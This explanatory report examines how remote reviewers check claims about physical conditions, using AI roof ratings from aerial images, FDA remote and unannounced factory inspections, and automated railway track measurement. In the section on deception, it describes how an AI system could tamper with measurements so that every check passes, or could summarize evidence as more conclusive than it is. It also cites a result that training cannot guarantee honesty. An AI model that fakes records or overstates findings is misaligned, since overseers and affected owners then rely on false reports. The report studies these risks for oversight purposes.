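# Verifying AI claims about the physical world when oversight happens remotely

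## How a physical condition reaches a remote reviewer

Remote verification means deciding whether a statement about a place is true without going there. Insurers do this with roofs, lenders with houses, railways with track and governments with crops. These decisions used to depend mostly on a visit. The Massachusetts Division of Insurance explains in *The Truth about Your Roof* (2024) that home insurers traditionally sent someone to the house, that some turned to virtual inspections at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic, and that some now use drone or satellite images. Increasingly, software also analyzes the images. CAPE Analytics, whose AI model rates roof condition in aerial photographs, supplies insurers that hold at least a fifth of the Texas home insurance market, according to McGlinchy's *In Texas, insurers are watching your home from above* (2025).

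A *claim* is an AI system's statement about a physical condition, such as "this roof is undamaged". A *remote reviewer* is a person who must accept or reject the claim without going to the place. The AI system bases the claim on a *record*, which may be a photograph, a sensor reading, a satellite image or a form. A *collector*, which is a person or device at the site or above it, makes the record. The reviewer therefore learns about the roof through the collector, the record and the AI system's claim, and may know nothing else about it.

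### Ten thousand roofs

Suppose an AI system judges 10,000 roofs from aerial images and reports that 12% are damaged. The reviewer has only the images and the system's verdicts.

That gives 1,200 claims of damage and 8,800 claims of no damage. A *false alarm* is a reported defect that is not there, and a *miss* is a real defect that the claim fails to report. With one verdict per roof, every false alarm is among the 1,200 and every miss is among the 8,800. The two kinds of error offset each other in the total, so if there were 400 of each, the headline figure of 12% would be exactly right even though 800 verdicts were wrong.

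Counting either kind of error requires *ground truth*, the measurement that people treat as correct when they score a claim. It usually comes from a *site visit*, an examination of the place by someone independent of whoever made the claim. But ground truth has errors of its own, and it is sometimes collected remotely. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying roof damage after wind hazards*, trained a model to measure roof damage in aerial images of Joplin, Missouri, after the 2011 tornado. Their ground truth was a set of labels that two people drew on those same images and a third person reviewed. They warn that the labels "may not fully reflect the physical damage to the roof". On average, the model's damage ratio (the damaged share of the roof area it could assess) differed from the labelled ratio by 6.66%. That is close agreement, but the model and the people used the same images,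 so they could agree this closely and both be wrong about the roof.

### Where errors enter

The person or device collecting evidence for a remote reviewer may be unable to detect a defect. *Condensation Related Failure of Wood Roof Sheathing* (Martin and Vorley, 2017) describes a warehouse near Reno, Nevada, built in 2007. Moisture from the heated interior condensed on the underside of the roof boards, and by 2012 large areas had rotted. The rot was found during alterations for a tenant. An overhead camera would have recorded an ordinary roofing membrane, and a visitor looking up from the warehouse floor would have seen white vinyl covering the insulation. Engineers later fixed wireless sensors to the underside of the boards and measured moisture contents above 35% in places. Keeping wood at 20% or less prevents decay.

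*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls a variable *observable* for someone who has direct access to it and *latent* for someone who does not. The same rot can therefore be observable for an engineer with a moisture sensor and latent for a reviewer with a photograph.

Trees and shadow also hide roofs. Sun and colleagues gave their model a separate label for shadowed roof and excluded those areas from the damage ratio, *D* / (*D* + *I*), where *D* is the damaged area and *I* is the intact area. If a block of houses is half in shadow, a ratio of zero means only that the model found no damage in the other half.

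The collector may also be looking elsewhere. *Recov-Vision* (2025) points out that overhead views are poorly suited to judging whether people can live in a building when the answer depends on boarded windows or blocked doors. In another case, where people made all the judgements, drone video from May 2019 shows a fracture in a steel girder of the Interstate 40 bridge over the Mississippi at Memphis, but nobody acted on it for two years. According to the Arkansas Department of Transportation's *ARDOT Confirms Failure in Inspection Process* (2021), the contractor had flown the drone to inspect the cables and the upper part of the bridge, and inspecting the steel below was not part of its job that day.

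Records can also be old, false, or of the wrong place. In 2023 the insurer Nationwide told a homeowner in Austin that it would not renew the policy because an aerial photograph showed a roof in poor condition. The homeowner's roof was a year old. After the owner complained to the state, Nationwide admitted that an employee had reviewed "the wrong aerial report". McGlinchy, who obtained the file, could not establish whether the picture was out of date or showed another house. Homeowners in Maine have complained of both problems, and the Maine Bureau of Insurance notes in *Use of Aerial Imagery by Homeowners Insurers* that some of the images were more than 18 months old.

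Lawmakers have started to regulate the age of images. From 1 January 2027, a Georgia insurer that drops a customer because of an aerial image must supply a date-stamped copy or access to one, and the image must be less than about a year old. But an image that meets the age limit may still predate a repair, as an executive at the imagery company Nearmap points out in Rabb's *Georgia's 'Strongest Insurance Bill' Kicks in Jan. 1* (2026).

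Instruments can also produce false records when no one intends to deceive. Friedl and colleagues imagine an AI system that answers questions about the weather from a station's readings. The wind gauge jams, and every report after that reads "no wind".

The model then interprets the record, and it can make mistakes. Sun and colleagues found that a simpler version of their system, which used a single model for the whole task, missed some destroyed roofs because they looked like the surrounding debris. Such omissions are among the worst errors in a damage survey. Unfamiliar buildings can also reduce accuracy. When the team moved the system from Missouri to images of Jamaica after Hurricane Melissa, its overlap score was 0.500. For each category, this score divides the area that both the model and human labellers assign to it by the area that either assigns to it. The results are then averaged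 across categories, and 1 means perfect agreement. Further training on fewer than 100 labelled images raised the score to 0.728.

False alarms at this link tend to be duller. A couple in Fairfield, California, lost their cover over an aerial image that supposedly showed roof damage, and by their own account, in Moneywise's *'Bad way to be treated'*, the "damage" was their solar panels. Stains are another source. The Connecticut Insurance Department, in its *Consumer Advisory* (2026), repeats an earlier instruction to insurers not to drop customers over discoloration or streaking, which it classes as cosmetic. Near Galveston, Texas, State Farm demanded a new roof from a homeowner whose roofing company found that the old one needed a thorough scrubbing. (The roofer was independent of the insurer, though hardly of the owner who was paying.)

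The reviewer is the last link. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write that successful monitoring requires the relevant information to be available and the reviewer to notice it and interpret it correctly. They add that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly. In the roof example, the number of roofs adds to that pressure. Sun and colleagues cite 10 to 15 minutes as the time a person needs to assess one building from images after a disaster. At that pace, the 10,000 roofs would take roughly 1,700 to 2,500 hours, about a year of one person's work, which would leave little reason to use the AI system.

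The reviewer will often read a sentence in place of the image. An image can support "no damage is visible in the parts of the roof that the camera could see", but not "the roof is in good condition". If an AI summary substitutes the second statement, it may still read fluently, but the reviewer loses the only hint that part of the roof was out of view.

Harm can follow even when every component of a system works properly, as Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) stress in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They apply to AI a safety engineering method that models a system as a loop, in which a controller acts on a process and learns about it through sensors. A conscientious reviewer with a sharp photograph of the Reno warehouse and a correct reading of that photograph would still have approved a rotten roof.

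### What rereading can and cannot catch

Rereading means checking the claim against the same record again, whether the second reader is the reviewer, a colleague or another model, so it can catch errors made after the collector finished. If the couple in Fairfield are right about their solar panels, a careful second look at the picture could have settled the matter. The fracture in the Memphis bridge is visible in images from as early as 2016, according to ENR's *Analysis Traces Mississippi River Bridge Beam Crack to Fabrication*, so for about five years someone searching those images for a crack could have found one.

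Additional readers of an image cannot correct errors that arose earlier in the chain. If there is rot under sound shingles, the picture shows only sound shingles. Every reader will agree on that, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Every reader may also accurately describe a clear picture of the house next door. Date stamps and coordinates help because a reviewer can check them against the calendar and the address, but they are part of the record too, and a wrong picture can carry a wrong label. Misread stains can sometimes be corrected, because a closer look at the image may distinguish algae from wear, but the image may also be too coarse to tell.

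Nationwide's mistake came to light because the owner knew the roof's age, which the picture didn't show. Complaints like this catch false alarms much better than misses. An owner who loses cover over a false alarm has every reason to object, while an owner whose damaged roof passes as sound gets a renewal and doesn't complain. In the roof example, complaints would expose some of the false alarms among the 1,200 and almost none of the misses among the 8,800. The homeowners' disputes that reach regulators and newspapers are overwhelmingly about false alarms, but this doesn't mean that misses are rare.

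The advantage of a site visit is that the visitor can compare the claim with the condition itself, but the visitor can still miss a defect. The Memphis crack began inside the girder in the 1970s, and ultrasonic testing in 1982 did not find it. By 2016 it was visible from outside, but inspectors did not report it that year or in any inspection through 2020, according to Equipment World's *Inspection Failure*. One inspector was responsible for that part of the bridge in four of those five years.

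### Three questions a reviewer may be asking

Doubts about the 10,000 verdicts can come from quite different worries, and a check that resolves one may be useless for another.

An owner who is about to lose insurance cover over an AI system's claim about their roof wants to know whether that claim is true. Only evidence about that roof can settle this, such as a newer photograph, a receipt from a roofing company, or a visit. The system's 97% accuracy rate doesn't help, because the owner argues that this roof is among the 3% it gets wrong.

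Someone who acts on the total of many claims needs to know how often such claims are true. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) describes how an insurer could combine damage estimates across a storm area to plan its reserves before anyone has inspected every property. The insurer can tolerate many wrong verdicts if it knows how many there are and whether they tend to overstate or understate the damage. It can learn this by inspecting randomly chosen roofs, and it may need surprisingly few. Inspecting only the suspicious-looking roofs would not work, because they are not typical.

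*Is someone deceiving us?* is the hardest of these questions to answer, because the errors are deliberate. *Measurement tampering* means making the record look right without making the condition right. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents a toy version written in code. A vault holds a diamond, and three measurements check the shine of the contents, their hardness, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one example, a robber takes the diamond, a rock of equal hardness remains, and altered code fakes the other two results, so all three measurements pass even though the diamond is gone. The researchers wrote the tampering themselves, so the example shows how tampering can work but not how often it occurs.

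Three measurements that agree are better than one when errors are accidental, but under tampering a forger may have made them agree. A low error rate offers little reassurance either, since a handful of forged images among 10,000 would barely change it, and a forger would pick roofs that nobody was likely to visit. The useful checks are unpredictable visits and records that the suspect could not have influenced. The suspect may be an owner, a contractor or the AI system itself. Training does not rule out the AI system, because Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about a system's behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct.

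### Three positions

Consumer advocates such as Texas Watch, and many affected owners, tend to want someone to inspect a site in person before anyone acts on a claim about it. Insurers, their trade associations and the companies that sell imagery tend to prefer relying on remote records, with visits as the exception. Some regulators take a middle position, including the Maine bureau and the Tennessee Department of Commerce & Insurance, in *TDCI Shares Important Considerations for the Use of Aerial Imagery* (2026). They accept aerial images as one tool and want recent, clear information, "through a physical inspection or otherwise", when the images are inconclusive. Statisticians and auditors are more likely to propose visiting a *random sample* of sites, chosen by chance with known probabilities, so that the results also apply to the sites nobody visits.

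## The case for going to look in person

People who inspect things for a living tend to want to keep doing it on site. Railway track workers object to automated inspection, and drug inspectors have similar doubts about video. For *Drug Safety* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed ten current and former investigators at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). All ten preferred visiting a drug factory to assessing it remotely, except in limited circumstances. This is weak evidence, because visiting factories is their job and GAO did not choose them to be representative, but they had experience of both methods.

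The FDA's experience is a good test of remote oversight because the agency stopped most factory visits in March 2020, spent about two years judging many factories from documents and occasionally video, and then decided which remote methods to keep. People, not AI systems, made those judgements.

### What a visitor can do

Much of the case for visiting in person is that inspectors can choose what they see, for example by walking around to the back of a machine. In a *remote interactive evaluation*, the FDA's term for an assessment by live video, teleconference and screen-sharing, the factory controls the camera. FDA officials told GAO that investigators see only what the factory shows them and cannot be sure that the view is complete. Thick walls and machinery also block Wi-Fi, so some rooms may be impossible to show on video even when the factory cooperates.

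A visitor can also smell damp, touch a surface, open a cabinet or dig a hole. In the Reno warehouse, a visitor would have had to cut the vinyl to see the rot. Visitors who open things and take samples therefore have a much bigger advantage over a camera than visitors who walk through with a checklist. In Congress, Representative Morgan Griffith questioned whether remote inspections could identify unsanitary conditions, according to *Frequency and Quality of Foreign FDA Inspections*.

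Questions are also easier to ask in person. On site, investigators can ask about records as they read them. When the FDA requested records remotely, it communicated with factories mostly by email, and three of the ten investigators told GAO that factories had sent the wrong documents. Two foreign regulators also missed being able to see gestures and other signs of nervousness. GAO offers no evidence that inspectors interpret those signs correctly, and a technician may be nervous because they dislike inspections.

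Conversations on site can be less reliable when the inspector needs an interpreter. FDA investigators working abroad have generally relied on interpreters supplied by the factory, which Mary Denigan-Macauley of the Government Accountability Office told lawmakers raises serious concerns about accuracy, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's trade news service. The FDA has designed a trial of independent interpreters in China, but in May 2024 it did not expect to start the trial before the next fiscal year.

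A visitor is also personally accountable for the report. If a factory that passed turns out to be filthy, its managers and the public can ask the visitor which rooms they entered. Personal responsibility did not get the crack in the Memphis bridge reported, but it let people work out afterwards who should have seen it.

### What the FDA did when travel stopped

In March 2020 the FDA paused all inspections except those it considered critical. It resumed normal domestic work in July 2021 and began resuming foreign work the following March. GAO's counts of drug inspections, by US fiscal year (October to September), show how far they fell:

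| Fiscal year | Foreign | Domestic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 977 | 694 | 1,671 |
| 2020 | 374 | 376 | 750 |
| 2021 | 59 | 306 | 365 |
| 2022 | 276 | 487 | 763 |
| 2023 | 621 | 444 | 1,065 |

The 2023 inspection total was still 36% below the 2019 total. Inspections in India, which has more factories making drugs for the US market than any other foreign country, fell from 305 in 2019 to nine in 2021.

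The FDA had three substitutes for its own inspections. One was other regulators' inspection reports, which still depend on somebody visiting the factory. The FDA replaced about 100 of its inspections with reports by European regulators on factories in their own countries in fiscal 2019, more than 160 in 2020 and almost 200 in 2023. This works less well where the FDA most needs it. The number of FDA inspections replaced by European reports on factories elsewhere, including India and China, fell from about 30 in 2021 to fewer than five in 2023 because European inspectors were traveling less. The reports also vary in quality. One regulator sent the FDA a three-page report with too little detail to use.

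The second substitute was to demand records. Before the pandemic, the FDA had used this power for ten factories in places with travel warnings. In fiscal 2021 it made nearly 600 such reviews to gather information it would normally collect during an inspection. It also sent about 700 requests to hand sanitizer makers after tests found toxic methanol in some products. That is nearly twice the total number of drug inspections it made in fiscal 2021. Some factories failed to respond to these targeted reviews or sent inadequate answers, so the FDA issued warning letters and stopped imports. Records requests are good at exposing a company that has no test results to send, but less good at detecting convincing false results.

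The FDA rarely used the third substitute, the video evaluation. It conducted nine in three years, all of foreign factories. Each was connected with a request for its approval or emergency authorization, so each company had a reason to cooperate.

As travel resumed, the FDA cut back on using remote assessments in place of inspections, although it continued to request records for narrower purposes. Officials told GAO that these assessments took largely the same investigators about as long as inspections, apart from travel, and showed them less, so they would rather spend the time on site. This is stronger evidence for going in person than the investigators' preferences, because it means that remote assessments save much less than supposed.

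It is harder to establish whether drugs became less safe during the pause in onsite inspections. Eglovitch (2023), in *FDA's lack of onsite inspections may have compromised drug quality, study says*, reports that a team led by the economist Emily Cuddy studied monthly inspections from 2012 through 2022, and that its analysis suggests the pause may have harmed drug quality. The FDA gave its most serious classification to 30% of inspections in fiscal 2021, up from 13% in 2019. That increase is easy to misread, because the number of inspections with that classification did not rise. The FDA was making far fewer routine visits and concentrating on urgent cases, including factories it already suspected.

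### Why a video tour is not legally an inspection

Under US law, an inspection generally involves FDA officers physically entering the premises. *Conducting Remote Regulatory Assessments* (2025), the FDA's final guidance to industry, therefore states that a remote assessment of a drug factory, whether by video or through documents, is not an inspection. After a remote assessment, investigators do not issue a Form 483, the list of objectionable conditions that a factory may receive after an inspection. If they visit later, they confirm anything they noticed remotely before listing it on the form.

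The FDA has more power in an inspection than in a video evaluation, and that difference matters more than the paperwork. A factory cannot opt out of an inspection, but it can decline a video evaluation or withdraw halfway through, and the FDA will not penalize it for that alone. GAO notes, for example, that the FDA can take action if a factory refuses to let a visiting investigator photograph a piece of equipment, but not if it refuses to point the camera at the same equipment during a video tour.

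Drug makers must comply with records requests, and the FDA has warned two Chinese ingredient manufacturers for refusing, according to RAPS's *FDA warns Chinese API manufacturers for refusing records requests, quality oversight*. All six industry groups that GAO interviewed thought a phone call or video meeting would speed up records reviews. But FDA officials said that adding one would turn a compulsory review into a voluntary evaluation, and investigators hesitated to give the company the chance to decline.

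Some of the case for visits depends on current law, so Congress could weaken that case by changing the law. In its budget requests for fiscal 2023, 2024 and 2025, the FDA asked for the power to require video evaluations. With that power, an investigator could order the camera to be turned but still couldn't smell the room.

Under the 2025 guidance, the FDA may use remote assessments when travel is impossible, to prepare for a visit, to follow up a complaint, to decide which factories to inspect first, or to check that a factory has corrected a problem. If it takes regulatory action based on a remote assessment, it generally visits the site to confirm the corrections. A separate guidance from September 2025 allows remote methods to replace some inspections before the FDA approves a drug. *FDA finalizes guidance on alternative inspection tools* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports that this guidance does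 not cover routine surveillance of drugs already on sale or visits prompted by a suspected problem. The FDA has since revised its program for pre-approval inspections along similar lines, according to RAPS's *FDA revises compliance guide on pre-approval inspections*.

So the agency is most willing to skip a visit when a company wants something from it, particularly if the factory has a good record, but it still wants to send someone when it suspects a problem.

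### Weeks of notice

A visit loses some of its value if the factory knows the date. FDA inspections in the United States are generally unannounced, but foreign factories have had up to 12 weeks' notice. Denigan-Macauley told lawmakers that this lets them correct problems first, so investigators are less likely to see how the factory normally runs. An announced visit is like a video tour in that the factory has some control over what the inspector sees.

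Sweeney (2025), in *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates*, lists visas, safety, translators and the high cost of foreign inspections as reasons the FDA gave notice. Notice also makes it more likely that the right staff and records will be there.

The FDA has tried surprise inspections before. In 2013 Altaf Lal, the new head of its India office, proposed making every inspection in India unannounced or on short notice. *You'll never look at a pill bottle the same way again* (Chemjobber, 2019) quotes the journalist Katherine Eban's account of one visit in January 2014. The inspectors had planned to arrive on a Monday but feared that the factory had found out, so they went a day early. Eban calls the program's results "instantaneous", though her account is not a controlled comparison. The FDA ended the program in 2015, and she found no good explanation, according to Newsweek (2019).

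Since March 2022, the FDA has been running a pilot in India and China in which it inspects some drug factories with at least eight weeks' notice and others unannounced, meaning with 72 hours' notice or less and sometimes under an hour. It plans about 250 inspections of each kind and will compare the number and type of violations as well as the costs. By May 2024 it had started 114 inspections in India, 94 of them unannounced, and 28 in China, 16 of them unannounced.

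The results GAO reports from the first phase in India concern logistics. On two unannounced visits, investigators found another country's regulator already there. Two more inspections could not go ahead as planned. One factory had gone out of business, and the other, whose products were already under an import alert, said it was not ready. The investigators went to other factories the next day. Surprise visits also need more staff. For safety, the FDA sends two investigators on each visit, whereas most of its inspections used to need only one.

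These findings show that surprise visits are feasible, but not that they find more than announced ones. Sweeney put the pilot at about 61% complete in October 2025, when its evaluation was still in progress. The pilot was about 62% complete by March 2026, according to *FDA official* (Eglovitch, 2026). The FDA does not appear to have published a comparison of what announced and unannounced inspections found.

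It expanded unannounced visits anyway. In May 2025 the FDA argued that foreign companies had enjoyed a "double standard", and that it found serious deficiencies abroad more than twice as often as at home, despite the advance notice. That figure compares foreign factories with domestic ones, so it doesn't measure how much factories hide when they have notice. Foreign factories may be worse, or the FDA may choose riskier ones to visit. If factories do use the notice to hide problems, the real gap is wider than the reported one.

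The share of FDA inspections in India and China that are unannounced has risen quickly. Miller and Zeta report in *Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise* that it rose from 47% of the India office's 139 inspections in fiscal 2025 to 87% of its 76 inspections in fiscal 2026 to date. For the China office, it rose from 19% of 192 to 61% of 114. The number of unannounced visits therefore went from roughly 65 to 66 in India and from 36 to 70 in China. India's share rose almost entirely because the office had made fewer announced visits, although the year was not over. An FDA official later said that unannounced drug inspections in the two countries had increased in fiscal 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026*.

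Surprise visits may also deter cheating, and a count of violations would not measure that effect. But if nearly every visit becomes a surprise, the FDA will have few announced visits to compare them with.

### Inspecting the same thing twice

The best way to measure what a visit adds is to have people inspect the same things both in person and remotely. Few studies outside housing do this, and the most careful of them is about pigs.

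*Evaluating remote post-mortem veterinary meat inspections on pig carcasses* (Almqvist, Berg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of 400 carcasses at a Swedish slaughterhouse. Two official veterinarians each inspected 200 carcasses on site, while the other inspected the same carcasses by live video and directed a technician who handled the meat. Three to six months later, after enough time for memories to fade, each vet watched recordings of the 200 carcasses they had inspected in person, so the researchers could compare the same vet's verdicts on site and from video.

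The researchers scored agreement on each of 22 possible findings as 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the share of carcasses on which the two verdicts agreed. Complete agreement scores 1, and agreement on half the carcasses scores 0. Vet A scored above 0.8 on 21 findings and vet B on 19. That is a strong result for video, and the researchers argue that switching from on-site to remote inspection matters less than switching vets.

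On-site and video decisions differed most on the hardest question, which was whether to condemn a whole carcass as unfit to eat when something was wrong with it. Vet A made the same decision on site and on video for 72 of 79 carcasses, but vet B did so for only 60 of 83. The researchers suspect that the recordings explain the difference. B watched A's videos, which averaged 4 minutes 45 seconds, while A watched B's, which averaged 6 minutes 35 seconds. B's average confidence fell from 4.61 out of 5 on site to 3.17 on video. A reviewer who can't direct the camera depends on how thorough someone else was, and the FDA's investigators complain about the same problem.

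High agreement can also hide disagreement about rare defects. Vet B's two verdicts on emaciation agreed for 98% of carcasses, a score of 0.96. But the published figures imply only four reports of emaciation, and the other method agreed with none of them, so all the agreement was on animals that neither method reported as emaciated. The same can happen with roofs when most are sound.

The study measured agreement between video and on-site inspection without a separate ground truth, so it cannot show which method was right when they differed. Video was not quicker either, since the on-site inspections took under two minutes on average. A hanging carcass is also easy to inspect remotely, because a technician can turn it over and the inspector does not need access to locked rooms.

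Other paired evidence is less directly relevant. *Test/Retest Reliability and Validity of Remote vs. In-Person Anthropometric and Physical Performance* compared two remote assessments and one in-person assessment of 74 cancer survivors and their supportive partners. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, remote and in-person results agreed at 0.98 for body weight but only 0.65 for an eight-foot walk. The two remote results for the walk agreed with each other at 0.47, so the remote measurement was unreliable regardless of how it compared with the in-person one.

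*Assessments of the quality systems of pharmaceutical distributors*, the study whose setting is closest to a drug factory, could not compare remote and on-site findings. It audited four distributors remotely. Two had been audited on site before, but with different data collection tools. The paper calls for a study comparing the findings of remote and on-site audits directly.

None of this evidence comes from sites whose owners have something to hide, where visits should help most. For factories, the case for going in person rests largely on argument and on the experience of people who have worked both in person and remotely. The argument is good, but we can't tell from it how many defects a remote reviewer would miss, and visitors miss things too, as errors by home appraisers show.

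### Sites that nobody sees

When a regulator insists on visits, the places its inspectors don't reach go unchecked. GAO counted 4,743 drug factories subject to FDA inspection in January 2024, and the FDA carried out 1,065 inspections in fiscal 2023. At that rate, inspecting every factory once would take about four and a half years, even if none was inspected twice. The FDA gives priority to riskier factories, so others can wait much longer. The 2020 pause in inspections increased the number of factories that the FDA had never inspected or had not inspected for five years, and the backlog was still affecting its inspection choices in 2024.

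US law allows companies to sell certain over-the-counter medicines without prior approval, so some drugs reach the public before any inspector has seen the factory, and inspectors sometimes arrive after people have been harmed. In December 2022 the FDA began investigating contaminated eye drops that led to deaths and loss of vision. Its inspection of the factory found that staff had not followed procedures to prevent contamination.

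In-person inspections are also hard to staff. FDA officials told GAO that travel was the biggest reason investigators left, and described one trip to China with 41 hours in transit. Between October 2021 and June 2024, the agency hired 105 investigators into its main pool and lost the same number. In June 2024, seven of its nine investigator posts in China were vacant. New recruits need two or three years' experience before they can inspect alone abroad, so hiring more people now adds few foreign visits at first.

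The shortage has continued. GAO's *FDA* (2026) reports that the agency had not fully implemented most of GAO's recommendations by December 2025. In March 2026 Sweeney said that the drug inspectorate had just over 200 people, with perhaps 45 more to come over the next year or so, and that the FDA had not managed to make surveillance visits every two years. The shortfall is worse for food. From 2018 to 2023 the FDA averaged 917 foreign food inspections a year, less than 5% of its target of 19,200, according to Flynn (2026) in *Today's Topic*.

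Supporters of visits can answer that the government should pay for more inspectors, and Representative Frank Pallone has argued for more funding and authority. But even at the fiscal 2019 level of 1,671 drug inspections, most of today's factories would go the year without a visit.

Another answer is to shorten each visit. *A centralized hybrid model for regulatory inspection readiness* describes an inspector who reviewed records from a group of radiation therapy clinics remotely, about two weeks before making a brief visit to each site. The remote review took an estimated one to two hours per site. When records were missing or unclear, the inspector emailed the clinic, and staff corrected them before the visit. This saves time when the aim is to get the records in order, but it also lets a dishonest site know, two weeks before the visit, what the inspector has noticed.

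## The case for judging from remote records

Busy railway track in the United States is inspected in person far more often than a drug factory. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railway safety, has required visual inspections since 1971. An inspector must look over most busy main lines twice a week, on foot or from a truck that can drive on rails. The railroads want fewer of these inspections and more measurements by instruments on passing trains. Their case for remote records is unusually strong because they argue that the instruments find defects inspectors can't see.

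The instruments mainly measure *track geometry*, the shape and position of the rails. This includes the distance between them (the *gage*), whether one is higher than the other, and how straight and level they run. Lasers and other sensors take the measurements, software compares them with federal limits, and a trained employee reviews the results. So the claim that a stretch of track is too wide comes from a measuring instrument, and no AI system judges whether the track as a whole is safe. Mortgage lenders that waive appraisals and governments that monitor farms by satellite also replace visits with records, but they have to infer more from those records.

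### What a train can measure

The instruments measure gage to within 0.04 inches, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Automatic Track Geometry Measurement System Technology Test Programs* (2021). An inspector on foot with good hand tools is more likely to get within an eighth of an inch. An inspector in a truck easily notices large deviations but has to stop and measure small ones.

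The Association of American Railroads' *Automated Track Inspections* points out that some track problems appear only when thousands of tons of freight roll over the rails. An inspector usually sees the rails without that weight, so a site visit may not supply the ground truth. An employee who checks a reported defect with hand tools may be using a less precise method than the instrument did, and could mistake a defect that appears only under a train for a false alarm.

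Instruments can also cover a lot of track. BNSF Railway, one of the largest freight railroads, mounts lasers under ordinary locomotives to measure the track at every foot. It expects to increase its automated inspection from 400,000 miles a year to about 5 million, according to Vantuono in *FRA Restores ATI Waivers. It's About Time!* At that rate, each mile of BNSF's 32,500-mile network would be measured every two or three days on average, without closing any track. Repeated measurements also let a railroad watch a dip deepen and repair it before it exceeds the legal limit.

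Inspecting track is also dangerous. Slips and falls are the largest source of employee injuries in FRA data, according to the Association of American Railroads' *Enhancing Rail Safety Through Automated Track Inspections* (2025), and inspection trucks face hazards at road crossings. Inspectors spent about a quarter less time on the track when railroads in test programs cut visual inspections to once a week. That figure is from MxV Rail, the association's research subsidiary, as cited in the Reason Foundation's *Expanding automated track inspection can improve rail safety* (2025). Less time on the track should mean fewer injuries, but FRA still wants the railroads to demonstrate this.

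The inspectors' union, the Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division (BMWED), agrees that automated cars find more defects than visual inspections do, according to Trains' *Federal court orders FRA to allow BNSF Railway to expand track inspection*. But the union does not accept that this justifies fewer visits, because inspectors look for much more than track geometry.

### Seven years of tests and lawsuits

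In 2018 FRA let BNSF test different mixes of automated and visual inspection on about 1,350 miles of track, mostly in Nebraska and Wyoming. Five other large railroads later began similar programs. Each planned to run instruments more often and cut visual inspections in stages, and had to meet safety targets before moving to the next stage. In January 2021 FRA gave BNSF a waiver covering its test territory and its route between Chicago and Los Angeles.

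BNSF soon asked to add more routes. FRA refused in March 2022 because an advisory group of railroads, unions and others was still studying the question. BNSF sued, and a federal appeals court told FRA to reconsider and explain its decision properly. FRA refused again. The advisory group ended its work in March 2024 without consensus, and that June the court ordered FRA to expand BNSF's waiver.

In the second ruling, *BNSF Railway Company v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2024), Judge Jerry Smith agreed with FRA that the choice was between automated inspection with full visual inspection and automated inspection with less of it, because railroads can run automated inspections without a waiver. Showing that instruments find many defects is therefore a good argument for using them, but a waiver depends on what would be lost by sending people less often. Smith also held that BNSF did not have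 to show that a waiver would improve safety, because the law requires only that it be in the public interest and "consistent with railroad safety".

The test programs provide better evidence for adding instruments than for removing people. According to the Reason Foundation, MxV Rail found that defects on the test routes fell from 3.08 to 0.24 per 100 miles inspected, and that reportable derailments caused by main track fell from 11 a year to three. But the Federal Railroad Administration (2025) noted in its later decision that several railroads never cut visual inspections below the legal minimum during their programs. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from using both methods in full.

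In April 2025 the railroads' association asked FRA to let its members cut visual inspections from twice a week to twice a month. Twelve senators and several unions objected. On 5 December 2025 FRA granted a five-year waiver that allowed a cut to once a week, and opened it to any railroad that accepted its conditions.

### What 4.54 and 0.01 compare

BNSF's own observations showed that manual inspections detected 0.01 defects per 100 miles and automated inspection detected 4.54, according to Smith (2023), in *BNSF Railway Company v. Federal Railroad Administration*. Taken at face value, these figures mean that automated inspection detected 454 times as many defects per mile as manual inspections.

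The figure of 0.01 defects per 100 miles almost certainly covers only geometry defects. Before the test programs began, visual inspectors on the test routes had found 10,645 defects unrelated to geometry. At 0.01 per 100 miles, they would have had to inspect more than 100 million miles of track to find that many. Geometry defects made up less than 4% of what the visual inspectors found.

Dividing by miles inspected also favors whichever method covers the track less often. Suppose a 100-mile line develops two defects in a month, and an inspector and an instrument each find a different one. If the instrument covers the line once and the inspector covers it almost nine times, the instrument's rate is 1 defect per 100 miles and the inspector's is about 0.12. Correcting BNSF's figures for an effect of this size would still leave the instruments far ahead on geometry.

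Other comparisons give very different ratios. Smith writes that in BNSF's first test, FRA found that automated inspection identified 200 defects for every one identified visually. Union Pacific reported a ratio of five to one in 2026. These ratios can all be correct, because they depend on the state of the track and how often each method covers it. None of them measures how many defects the instruments missed.

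### When the visits come back

FRA rejected the railroads' terms on almost every point that affected how quickly a person would reach a problem:

| | Railroads' request | FRA's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections | Twice a month | Once a week |
| Automated runs | Monthly | At least monthly |
| Action on a geometry defect | Within 72 hours | Within 24 hours of notification |
| Action on a severe geometry defect | Within 48 hours | On notification |
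| Return to full visual inspection | After two months over a limit | From the next inspection week |

At least once a month, a railroad must run an instrument over all the main track and sidings it has placed under the waiver. A trained employee reviews the data and may discard clear errors, such as a spike in gage where rails cross at a switch. Someone must then check every remaining defect at the site and report the measurement taken there.

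The railroad also has to have no more than 2.0 geometry defects per 100 miles tested, and no more than 0.1 severe ones. A defect is severe if trains would have to slow by at least two federal speed classes for the track to comply. If either rate exceeds its limit, the railroad must go back to full visual inspection the following week and continue until both rates are acceptable.

A dishonest railroad could try to keep that privilege by temporarily lowering the speed limit. Track with a lower limit may legally have rougher geometry, so a defect can pass inspection without being repaired. FRA forbids railroads to lower the limit over a whole stretch of track before an automated run and raise it again afterwards without doing maintenance. FRA does encourage railroads to slow trains over track they already think is bad, but they must keep the lower limit until they repair the track.

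A railroad can lower its defect rate without dishonesty by testing the same track more often, because the limits apply to defects per 100 miles *tested*. If a 100-mile line develops three defects in a month and the instrument runs once, the rate is 3.0 and the railroad fails. If the instrument runs four times and finds the same three defects in total, the rate is 0.75. Frequent testing improves safety by finding defects sooner, but it also makes the limit much easier to meet.

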